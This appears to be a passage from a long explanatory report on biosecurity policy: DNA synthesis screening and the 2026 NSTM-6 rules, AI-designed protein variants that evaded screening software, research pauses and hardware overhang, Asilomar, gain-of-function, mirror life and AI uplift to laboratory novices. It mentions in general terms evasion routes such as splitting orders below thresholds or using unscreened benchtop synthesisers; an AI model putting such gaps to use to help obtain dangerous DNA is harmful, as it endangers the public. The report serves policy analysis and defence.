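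In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set out goals for 2030 that reflect this problem. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. Finally, they want it to be hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers would let an order through, because an attacker who knew could order from those suppliers.

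#### AI-designed proteins

AI then exposed a weakness in the screening software itself. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, so AI design tools can propose versions with a different sequence that may keep the function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, found that thousands of AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins got past screening. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants in all, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

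The researchers worked with four DNA companies to fix the software. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by the study's senior author, Eric Horvitz, reports that the updated version is much better at flagging such proteins even after AI has altered their sequences. WBHM notes that it still misses a small fraction. If it missed 1% of the 75,000 designs, that would be 750. But these designs existed only on a computer, and one that gets past the software may not make a working toxin.

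This is probably the clearest example of differential development in biotechnology. The researchers looked for the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it, and suppliers had a repair by the time the paper was published. It was an easy case because the defence was already software, which suppliers could update without building anything. The next repair may be harder, since one expert who commented for the Science Media Centre saw a significant challenge in predicting which proteins of concern people might create in future. Software can look for relatives of a known toxin, but it has nothing to compare a dangerous protein with if that protein has no known relatives.

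#### The 2026 policy

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (DNA and RNA are nucleic acids), which replaced a 2024 framework. The old framework required laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its rules, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. But suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offered them a sample form for doing so.

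NSTM-6 adds outside checks, which the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test it by simulating attacks. Suppliers must also verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

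The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it. New machines must block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The rules take effect gradually and apply in full from October 2027.

The biggest gap in the policy is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to follow it. Many suppliers serve both these customers and customers the policy covers. They may decide to screen everyone, but they aren't required to. A supplier with only private customers doesn't have to change its practices.

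*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; Wang, 2026) relays comments from *Science* in which several biosecurity experts pointed out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than the threshold from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy old ones back. She added that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford nonetheless called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

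The policy is clearly stronger than the 2024 framework, but it is late given the danger, since it takes full effect 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

Epstein and colleagues describe the whole history as a series of reactive steps, which is nearly the opposite of planning to have the defence ready first. Screening is also partly a restriction, because it keeps dangerous DNA away from people who want it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of such partial barriers, which, like the locks on a house, are worth having even though they won't stop someone determined.

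### Defence and offence share knowledge

Defensive research can backfire by speeding up the danger, as the invented example showed, and in biology this is a practical worry. Vaccines that spread by themselves could protect wild animals, but the same methods could help someone design a contagious virus to cause harm. The mousepox researchers were working on pest control when they made a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Screening needs a good list of dangerous sequences, but that list could also help an attacker.

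A defence can also help an attacker without spreading any knowledge. Nielsen points out that a country with a vaccine could deny it to others, or release a disease its own people were protected against. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and that seems right for most of them, though a secret vaccine in a weapons programme would be an exception.

The best reply is to choose defences whose development does little to bring the danger sooner. Detection, protective equipment and screening software mostly meet this condition, but research that requires making a pathogen more dangerous mostly doesn't. In the example, getting the defence three years sooner removed the exposed years only if the danger came no more than one year sooner. Nobody can measure this spillover precisely, but a funder can often distinguish projects with almost none from those with a lot.

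### Someone has to decide what counts as defensive

Nielsen has found that well-informed people disagree about whether a technology is defensive, and that both sides often think the answer is obvious. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they might help people keep up with AI. Others thought they were obviously dangerous because companies or governments might use them to influence people's minds. Opinions also change over time. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed both superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put superintelligence on that list, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

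This disagreement is also about power. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars has shaped the study of existential risk, and they call for more democratic ways of judging it. If a few funders decide which technologies are protective, they are choosing for many people who never agreed to this. Nielsen adds that differential development assumes the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology, which favours people already comfortable with it.

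Sandberg replies that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but disagree less about what would make it safer. He also sees an advantage in having many funders, because only one has to recognise that a protective project is worthwhile for the work to begin. But it also takes only one funder to start a harmful project by mistaking it for a protective one, and this becomes more likely as the number of funders grows. Nielsen advises having independent people from varied backgrounds reassess such projects regularly. This might catch some errors before they do much harm, though it wouldn't settle the disputes.

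Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers a different answer in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving a central authority more control over them. Indoor air filters are a good biological example because they can remove a virus that nobody has identified yet, and the people in the room can switch them on without anyone's permission.

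Defensive acceleration relies more on speeding technologies up than on delaying them, which makes support easier to win. Sandberg observes that researchers resist cuts to their field but welcome new money. This emphasis also makes the choice of technologies more important, because delay offers less protection if a supposed defence turns out to help attackers. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay that builds on Buterin's idea, explores a stricter standard, under which a technology would work only when people are using it for defence. Drexler wanted much the same from missile shields in 1986. An air filter comes close to meeting this standard, but a vaccine doesn't, since it also protects an attacker.

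### Markets underpay for protection

Companies are good at safety when their customers can see the danger. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the model's first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. He calls this feedback the "safety loop". *Risk perception tort liability and emerging technologies*, by Galasso and Luo, found a similar effect in medical scanning. After heavily publicised radiation accidents, equipment makers put substantially more effort into radiation safety inventions relative to other goals, such as image quality.

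The loop works poorly for pandemics. Screening does not improve the DNA a laboratory buys, and it mostly protects strangers who will never know about it. A supplier that screens therefore pays for something its customers have little reason to value. According to NTI, the preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

Some of those companies have asked for a law. FAI, a policy organisation, helped to organise an open letter in June 2026, which it describes in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A company that already screens has a commercial reason to sign, since a law would impose the same cost on its rivals. That motive doesn't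 make the law a bad idea, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists among the risks regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. AEI reports that a bill from Republican senator Tom Cotton and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers. Hopkins thinks US requirements could also spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own versions.

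Governments can also underfund protection. NSTM-6 depends on NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software, but NTI notes that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

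## Do research pauses lead to sudden catch-up progress?

Research pauses have rarely led to sudden catch-up progress, though few have ended cleanly enough to test this. This matters for differential development, which relies partly on delaying dangerous technologies until defences are ready. If a delayed technology then advances in one large jump, people may be less prepared for it than if it had advanced steadily.

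### The argument against pausing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The pause was meant to give laboratories and experts time to develop safety protocols (Blue and Hogan, 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*). The hardware overhang argument against such a pause is that chips would keep improving in the meantime.

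If the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years, then after a four-year pause developers could buy four times as much as before ($2^{4/2}$) and might use all of it on the first system they train. Without the pause, they would have reached the same level in four yearly steps of about 1.4 times each. The pause therefore wouldn't lead to more powerful systems than steady progress would have, but nobody would have had a chance to study the systems in between.

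The jump is smaller if the pause cuts demand for chips, because chipmakers then have less reason to invest in better ones. If doubling takes three years instead of two, the four-year pause ends in a jump of about 2.5 times ($2^{4/3}$). If it takes four years, the jump is 2 times. The length of the pause matters even more. With the original two-year doubling, a six-month pause ends in a jump of only 19% ($2^{0.5/2} \approx 1.19$).

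Researchers also make progress by finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Suppose better methods would have brought another fourfold gain over the four years, and the pause stops that work completely. Developers who never paused would be 16 times ahead of where they started, while those who paused would restart with only the fourfold gain from chips. They would still jump, but to a level well below the old trend. After a real pause, the jump would probably land somewhere between that level and the old trend, because a ban on training large systems wouldn't stop researchers from testing ideas on small ones.

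### A search for precedents

In the 2023 AI Impacts study that described this worry, Jeffrey Heninger mainly searched for earlier examples. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He counted a match only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. He found no good example.

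The closest case to sudden catch-up progress was the land speed record, the highest speed anyone has driven over a kilometre or a mile. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939. Nobody broke the record again until 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963. The Second World War moved industry to more urgent work, but engines kept improving, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years, then progress stopped again without quite reaching the old trend. Heninger points out that few people were trying, since even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

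The graph that looked most like overhang was for fibre-optic cables, where progress stalled and then quickly returned to trend. The cause was technical, as most new generations of cable had needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever physicists came up with a new design.

Heninger also looked for bans that governments had later reversed completely, such as American Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved greatly during the ban, so alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper when it ended. He couldn't find comparable prices, so he looked at consumption instead, which was lower after Prohibition than before it. This is weak evidence, because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when many people had less money to spend.

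Heninger's last example is what advocates of nuclear power expect from looser safety rules. Nuclear power stations were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates argue that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't predict that costs would fall by a factor of a million, which is roughly what Heninger gets by extending the 1960s trend to the present.

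Heninger searched several hundred graphs, but he doesn't count the relevant cases, in which an outside force stopped a technology and later let it resume. He says that many graphs show a pause followed by similar or slower growth, but some of these pauses may have had technical causes. The search is good evidence that sudden catch-up progress after a pause is rare in the history of technology, but weaker evidence about what would happen in the unusual case of a pause imposed from outside and later lifted.

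Heninger offers three tentative explanations, and the first is that temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer. He cites a study of closely decided referendums in American states, which found that about 40% of the policies were still in force a century later. About 60% were not, so it would not be unusual for a ban to end.

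The second explanation is that a ban dispels hype. Investors move their money elsewhere, students choose other careers, and experienced people are slow to come back. The third is that a pause can reduce demand for the technology's inputs. Very fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts made no difference to engine makers. But AI developers are among the biggest customers for the chips best suited to AI, so an AI pause would hurt chipmakers.

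### The best replies

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog makes the strongest case against taking comfort from these graphs. The commenter argues that progress in many technologies depends mostly on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI's bottleneck may instead be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if work on the most advanced systems is paused. If so, most of the graphs are poor comparisons for AI. The land speed record is a better one, because record cars mainly needed powerful engines, which other industries paid to develop. It is also the only case in which Heninger found an outside pause followed by faster growth.

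The disagreement is therefore mostly about chips. Heninger and the commenter could both accept that overhang builds up when an input improves without help from the paused technology. They differ on how far this is true of AI, which depends partly on how the pause is designed. If companies may not train larger systems but may still sell access to existing ones, they will keep buying chips, and the overhang will grow. A pause that also limited chip sales would reduce the overhang but be much harder to agree on.

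Another reader suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, under which the main naval powers almost stopped building battleships while aircraft kept improving. During the Second World War, the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger examined this case and found something like overhang in the figures for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. He also found errors of up to a factor of ten in the data. In any case, a country at war builds warships as fast as it can, whether or not a treaty had limited it before.

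### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Heninger also describes a total ban on recombinant DNA experiments that gave way to strict rules, but the ban covered only some experiments.

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and worried that the bacteria could spread among people. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg was indignant but held off on putting the DNA into the bacteria. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms. Scientists began phoning Berg to ask for materials, and he found that some hadn't considered the dangers.

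In July 1974, Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight others published a letter calling for a halt. The halt covered only certain experiments and had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) finds that everyone complied, including scientists who disagreed with it.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met for four days at Asilomar. They struggled to agree, partly because nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if an experiment hurt someone. The organisers worked through the night on a proposal, and nearly everyone supported it the next morning. It allowed most research to resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, but ruled out some experiments as too dangerous.

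#### Containment levels

A containment level is a set of laboratory precautions matched to the assessed hazard of the work. The Asilomar proposal had four levels. Putting frog genes into a bacterium was near the bottom, and putting cancer-causing genes into a human virus was near the top. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted interim rules based on the proposal almost at once and issued its full Guidelines on June 23, 1976.

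The Guidelines combined physical and biological containment, so that if one failed, the other might still hold. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice at an open bench to sealed laboratories with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria intended not to survive outside the laboratory. But these bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so biological containment was less reliable than it seemed.

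This system let NIH change the rules for one kind of experiment without reopening the whole argument. In February 1978 Berg noted that scientists had done more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. NIH loosened the rules at the end of that year, especially for experiments with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and from 1981 relaxed the rules further.

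#### Was there a catch-up?

Recombinant DNA research grew fast. By early 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 projects. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980. Two years later US regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

There is no earlier trend to compare with this apparent catch-up growth. The easy method was only about a year old when Berg's letter appeared, and useful new techniques often spread quickly without any pause. The moratorium also lasted only seven months. If the field's tools had been doubling in power every two years, making up that time would have produced a jump of about 22% ($2^{7/24} \approx 1.22$), which would be hard to notice in a field growing this fast.

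The Guidelines restricted some experiments for longer, so more postponed work could have built up. But NIH loosened them in steps, which would have spread any catch-up over several years. In the hardware overhang argument, progress jumps because the ban ends completely on one day. Regulators can avoid much of that jump by lifting restrictions gradually, if they still have the authority to do so.

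The case provides little evidence of how much danger the moratorium prevented. Grace concludes that the hazards were probably close to non-existent, and doubts that the precautions would have been enough against severe hazards. Suppose that an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month and better precautions halve the chance. They halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Grace does credit Asilomar with improving laboratory safety in general, which had suffered as people with no training in handling microbes rushed into the field.

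#### Replacing the Guidelines

NIH cut back the Guidelines over the years but kept compliance with them as a condition of its funding. NIH (2018) proposed that its advisory committee stop reviewing trials that transfer genes into people, and that local biosafety committees review these trials in the same way as other research under the Guidelines. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines.

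NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) describes the existing Guidelines as based on a technique, whereas the new draft policy would be based on risk. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists what the draft would cover, including natural germs that cause disease in people, toxins, and genetically modified organisms other than plants. Under the existing Guidelines, a scientist who changed one gene in a harmless microbe could face a review that a colleague working with an unmodified dangerous virus would not, although other rules might apply to the virus.

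According to a comparison by NIH (2026), one committee member or a small group could approve some low-risk experiments that currently need the whole committee's approval. NIH would still have to approve the first request to lower containment for the most dangerous organisms. Institutions would have to publish their incident reports online. The proposed policy would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH doesn't fund, and would start six months after NIH publishes the final version. Public comments closed on October 19, 2026.

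Heninger is right that a temporary ban left permanent rules behind. But those rules loosened for decades, and the draft would loosen them for some work and tighten them for other work, so this history doesn't fit the idea that rules only get stricter.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

The US government imposed the second biological pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make the viruses that cause influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments, including private funding, to stop voluntarily.

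The pause covered only some research on these viruses. Scientists could still study and test natural strains, unless the tests were likely to make the virus more dangerous. Agencies could also exempt work they considered urgent for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Such exceptions can be reasonable. For example, ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test treatments in mice had to adapt either the animal or the virus.

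NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. In 2018 the department approved two influenza projects. No obvious burst of catch-up work followed, even though reading and making DNA had become cheaper during the three-year pause.

This is modest evidence against overhang, since the pause ended and the inputs to the research had improved by then. But nearly half of the halted projects had restarted early, and the new review would have slowed any rush. The number of such experiments also depends less on the price of DNA than on specialised laboratories, experienced people and a funder willing to defend them in public, and the pause didn't make any of these easier to obtain. Heninger's first explanation fits better here than it does for recombinant DNA, because a temporary pause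 led to a standing review and eventually, in July 2026, to what NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls an explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Mirror life

The third pause concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but known life is selective about which form it uses. For example, DNA uses right-handed sugars and proteins use left-handed amino acids.

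Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which are useful as medicines. But the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes two main dangers of a whole mirror bacterium. Immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and it might spread through the environment as an invasive species. In *Opening remarks* at a scientific workshop, Smith (2025) cited a 1992 letter in *Science* which argued that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and that anyone hoping to make it should think about this first.

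In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, "Mirror biology alert") publicly warned against creating mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had tried to create mirror life themselves before deciding against it. The scientists don't believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria, and several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for such work. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the group, told an association of immunologists that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" (AAI, 2025).

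Scientists agree most strongly that mirror life should not be created. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees on this. But scientists disagree about how close anyone is to creating it and how much related research to restrict. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert answered "not at all", because no one has come close to making it. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, said that going from mirror molecules to a living mirror bacterium would be an enormous leap, because all of its parts would have to work together. Another expert was terrified of a mirror organism escaping. At a National Academies workshop, individual speakers suggested that natural barriers might prevent a self-copying mirror organism, and that more research could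 bring experts' assessments of the risk closer together.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, gives a possible arrival time for mirror life of ten to 30 years. The range is wide, but even ten years leaves time to negotiate. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is 50 years has reason to put less effort into prevention now, but no strong reason to oppose a ban, because nobody is making mirror life.

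Overhang is a more serious worry for mirror life than in the other two cases, although nobody plans to lift the ban. Research on mirror molecules and artificial cells continues, and it could make the forbidden last step easier. Suppose that building a mirror bacterium would take 100 person-years of skilled work today, and that better tools halve this every four years. After 20 years it would take about three person-years ($100/2^5$), which a small laboratory could manage. The sudden progress would then come from somebody breaking the ban. An effective ban might therefore need to cover some of the tools as well, but scientists agree least about restricting those, and the useful medicines depend on them. Some funders have already asked the synthetic biologists they support to avoid work that would make mirror life possible.

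Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, also for RAND, conclude that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They see little use in adjusting the rules as evidence comes in, since there are few reliable warning signs. NIH could adjust its rules for recombinant DNA because it had 250 experiments to learn from, whereas even one experiment with mirror bacteria might be too many. The strategy also advises the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China from the start. It treats defences against mirror organisms as a limited fallback, so a short delay would not give protective technology time to arrive first, and the pause would have to last indefinitely.

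### Why scientists were able to stop

The people who called for a halt in 1974 were leaders of a small field. They knew many of the scientists they were asking to stop, and they were giving up experiments of their own. They also asked for little, and Grace notes that Berg's group limited the list of experiments partly so that others would accept it.

Funders mattered more after the moratorium ended. NIH paid for most of the research, so a condition on its grants applied to almost every American laboratory. Companies didn't have to follow the Guidelines but did, often more carefully than universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Scientists also feared that Congress would write the rules if they didn't. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills on the subject.

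Low immediate profit also helped. Genentech didn't exist in 1974, and researchers lost some discoveries but no sales during a delay of a few months. Berg later said that people lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar would be harder to reach today, because the field is larger and has more intense competition and commercial pressure. The gain-of-function pause didn't need agreement among scientists, since the government could stop paying for the work and few private funders wanted to take over. Mirror life has a tiny research community and no product to sell, so it may be the easiest of the three to stop, at least while the research remains difficult.

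An AI pause would start with few of these advantages, since large companies do much of the most advanced work and sell the results. In 2000, organisers of the original Asilomar meeting returned there with ethicists, historians and officials. Blue and Hogan report that this group judged the old approach no longer appropriate even for biotechnology, because opinion on the field had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Scientists used a broader version of the approach in 2015 to discuss editing human embryos, but He Jiankui edited some three years later.

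#### Who defined the problem

Critics also object to what Asilomar left out. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that participants looked mainly at experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored what companies or others might do with the technology. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke there, told the scientists that weighing the risks of their experiments against the benefits was "a social decision".

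The scientists also had reasons to judge their own work leniently. Berg and others noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Pollack, who first raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if his own research had been at stake. Blue and Hogan see a wider problem in letting the people who develop a technology decide what counts as a risk and leaving everyone else to react.

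Berg and the biologist David Baltimore, another organiser, believe that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right, since four days were barely enough to agree on laboratory precautions, and a debate about human genetic engineering could have gone on for years. But a narrow agenda also limits what a pause can achieve. In seven months, scientists had time to sort experiments by the danger of an accident, but not to plan for deliberate misuse.

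In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Distillations recounts that the board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Nobel laureates. The board recommended letting the research go ahead, although scientists had feared that outsiders would ban it. The city then adopted essentially the NIH Guidelines as local law, which made them binding on everyone doing the work in Cambridge, regardless of who funded it.

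## Does biological knowledge run ahead of the ability to use it?

Biological knowledge runs well ahead of most people's ability to use it. Anyone can download the genomes of thousands of organisms, companies ship made-to-order DNA, and AI tools generate designs for proteins that have never existed. Yet when 153 novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in 2025, only nine completed the core tasks. This gap is a capability overhang, but unlike the hardware overhang in the argument against an AI pause, it can build up without anyone stopping work. People disagree about why the gap persists and how fast it is closing.

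### Four bottlenecks

Someone who wants to make a working organism needs a design, materials, practical skill and a way to test the result. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, suggests asking what currently keeps people safe and whether a new technology would remove it. In 2015 Stanford researchers engineered yeast that turned sugar into opioids, but it made so little that a single dose of a common painkiller would have taken thousands of litres, which made it impractical for drug dealers. The design and the yeast existed, but nobody could yet produce the drugs at scale. A company co-founded by the lead researcher has since solved that problem, but its process is proprietary and its factory is guarded like any other chemical plant, so most people still can't make opioids this way at scale.

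An invented example shows how the gap could close. Suppose an amateur wants to engineer a microbe that makes a medicine. The amateur has a 10% chance of finding a workable design, an 80% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work properly and a 25% chance of testing the result well enough to fix it. If these chances are independent, the amateur succeeds one time in 1,000 ($0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.25$). An AI tool that always supplies a workable design raises this to one in 100. If the laboratory work later becomes certain to succeed too, the chance rises to one in five. The second increase looks much more dramatic, largely because it came last. In the opposite order, making the laboratory work certain would have raised the chance only to one in 50, and the design tool would then have raised it to one in five.

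The same tool helps people more when they already have the other things they need. A trained biologist with an 80% chance of doing the laboratory work properly starts with a 1.6% overall chance of success, and the design tool raises that to 16%, while the amateur gains less than one percentage point. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly separates the risk that dangerous abilities spread to more people from the risk that they become more powerful. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

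Part of the gap exists because the knowledge is missing, so it isn't overhang. By late 2024 scientists had deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the COVID-19 virus in one database, but the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that they had measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A better AI model can't make up for the missing measurements. In other cases the knowledge exists but most people can't use it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and anyone can look up the results for free. A reporter for the publication Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched for a half-remembered protein and understood little of the results.

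### The case that skill keeps the gap wide

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't convey. For example, someone can follow a bread recipe exactly and still bake a hard, dense loaf.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, draws her main evidence from state weapons programmes. She describes how a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there had extensive written protocols and samples, but needed five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, staff and conditions took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from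 the original. Smallpox production at another site also needed in-person help from the weapon's designers.

Their difficulties are striking because these were trained people with government support. But they were trying to produce a finished weapon in a state programme, and a small group might attempt something less demanding. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that analysts focus too much on designing a dangerous microbe and too little on the later stages, which each need different expertise and have to fit together. Secret programmes also tend to organise work in ways that hinder learning. If so, the chances in the invented example aren't independent, and doing well at one stage may not help much with the next.

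Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist and social scientist, found the same reliance on practised skill in a civilian laboratory. The team that made poliovirus in 2002 had written protocols, but Vogel found that it also made extensive use of intuitive skills acquired over years, as The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* reports. In a 2013 talk, which Angeli Patel wrote up for Georgia Tech, Vogel argued that analysts of weapons threats concentrate on codified knowledge and forget tacit knowledge. In a later paper, described in NC State's *The Devil's in the Details*, she doubts that terrorists could readily exploit synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed parts, but also finds that outsiders poorly understand the daily work of synthetic biology laboratories.

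Undergraduate teams have tested how much standard parts and open instructions help in the annual iGEM competition, where they build biological systems from a shared registry of parts. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, drew on studies of these teams and found that many parts didn't work reliably, experiments often failed, and the teams needed guidance from senior scientists. One student who had planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics.

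Whether AI can replace this skill depends on the kind of skill. Jefferson and colleagues distinguish knowledge that somebody could write down but hasn't, physical skill, and knowledge that a team has only collectively. AI is most likely to help with the first kind, since a model can piece it together from many sources. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. That could be true of troubleshooting, but it's less plausible for manual dexterity. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices can't recognise errors in the advice they get.

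In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and his work didn't involve keeping organisms alive, as much biological work does.

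### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this question directly. The study recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed. The tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

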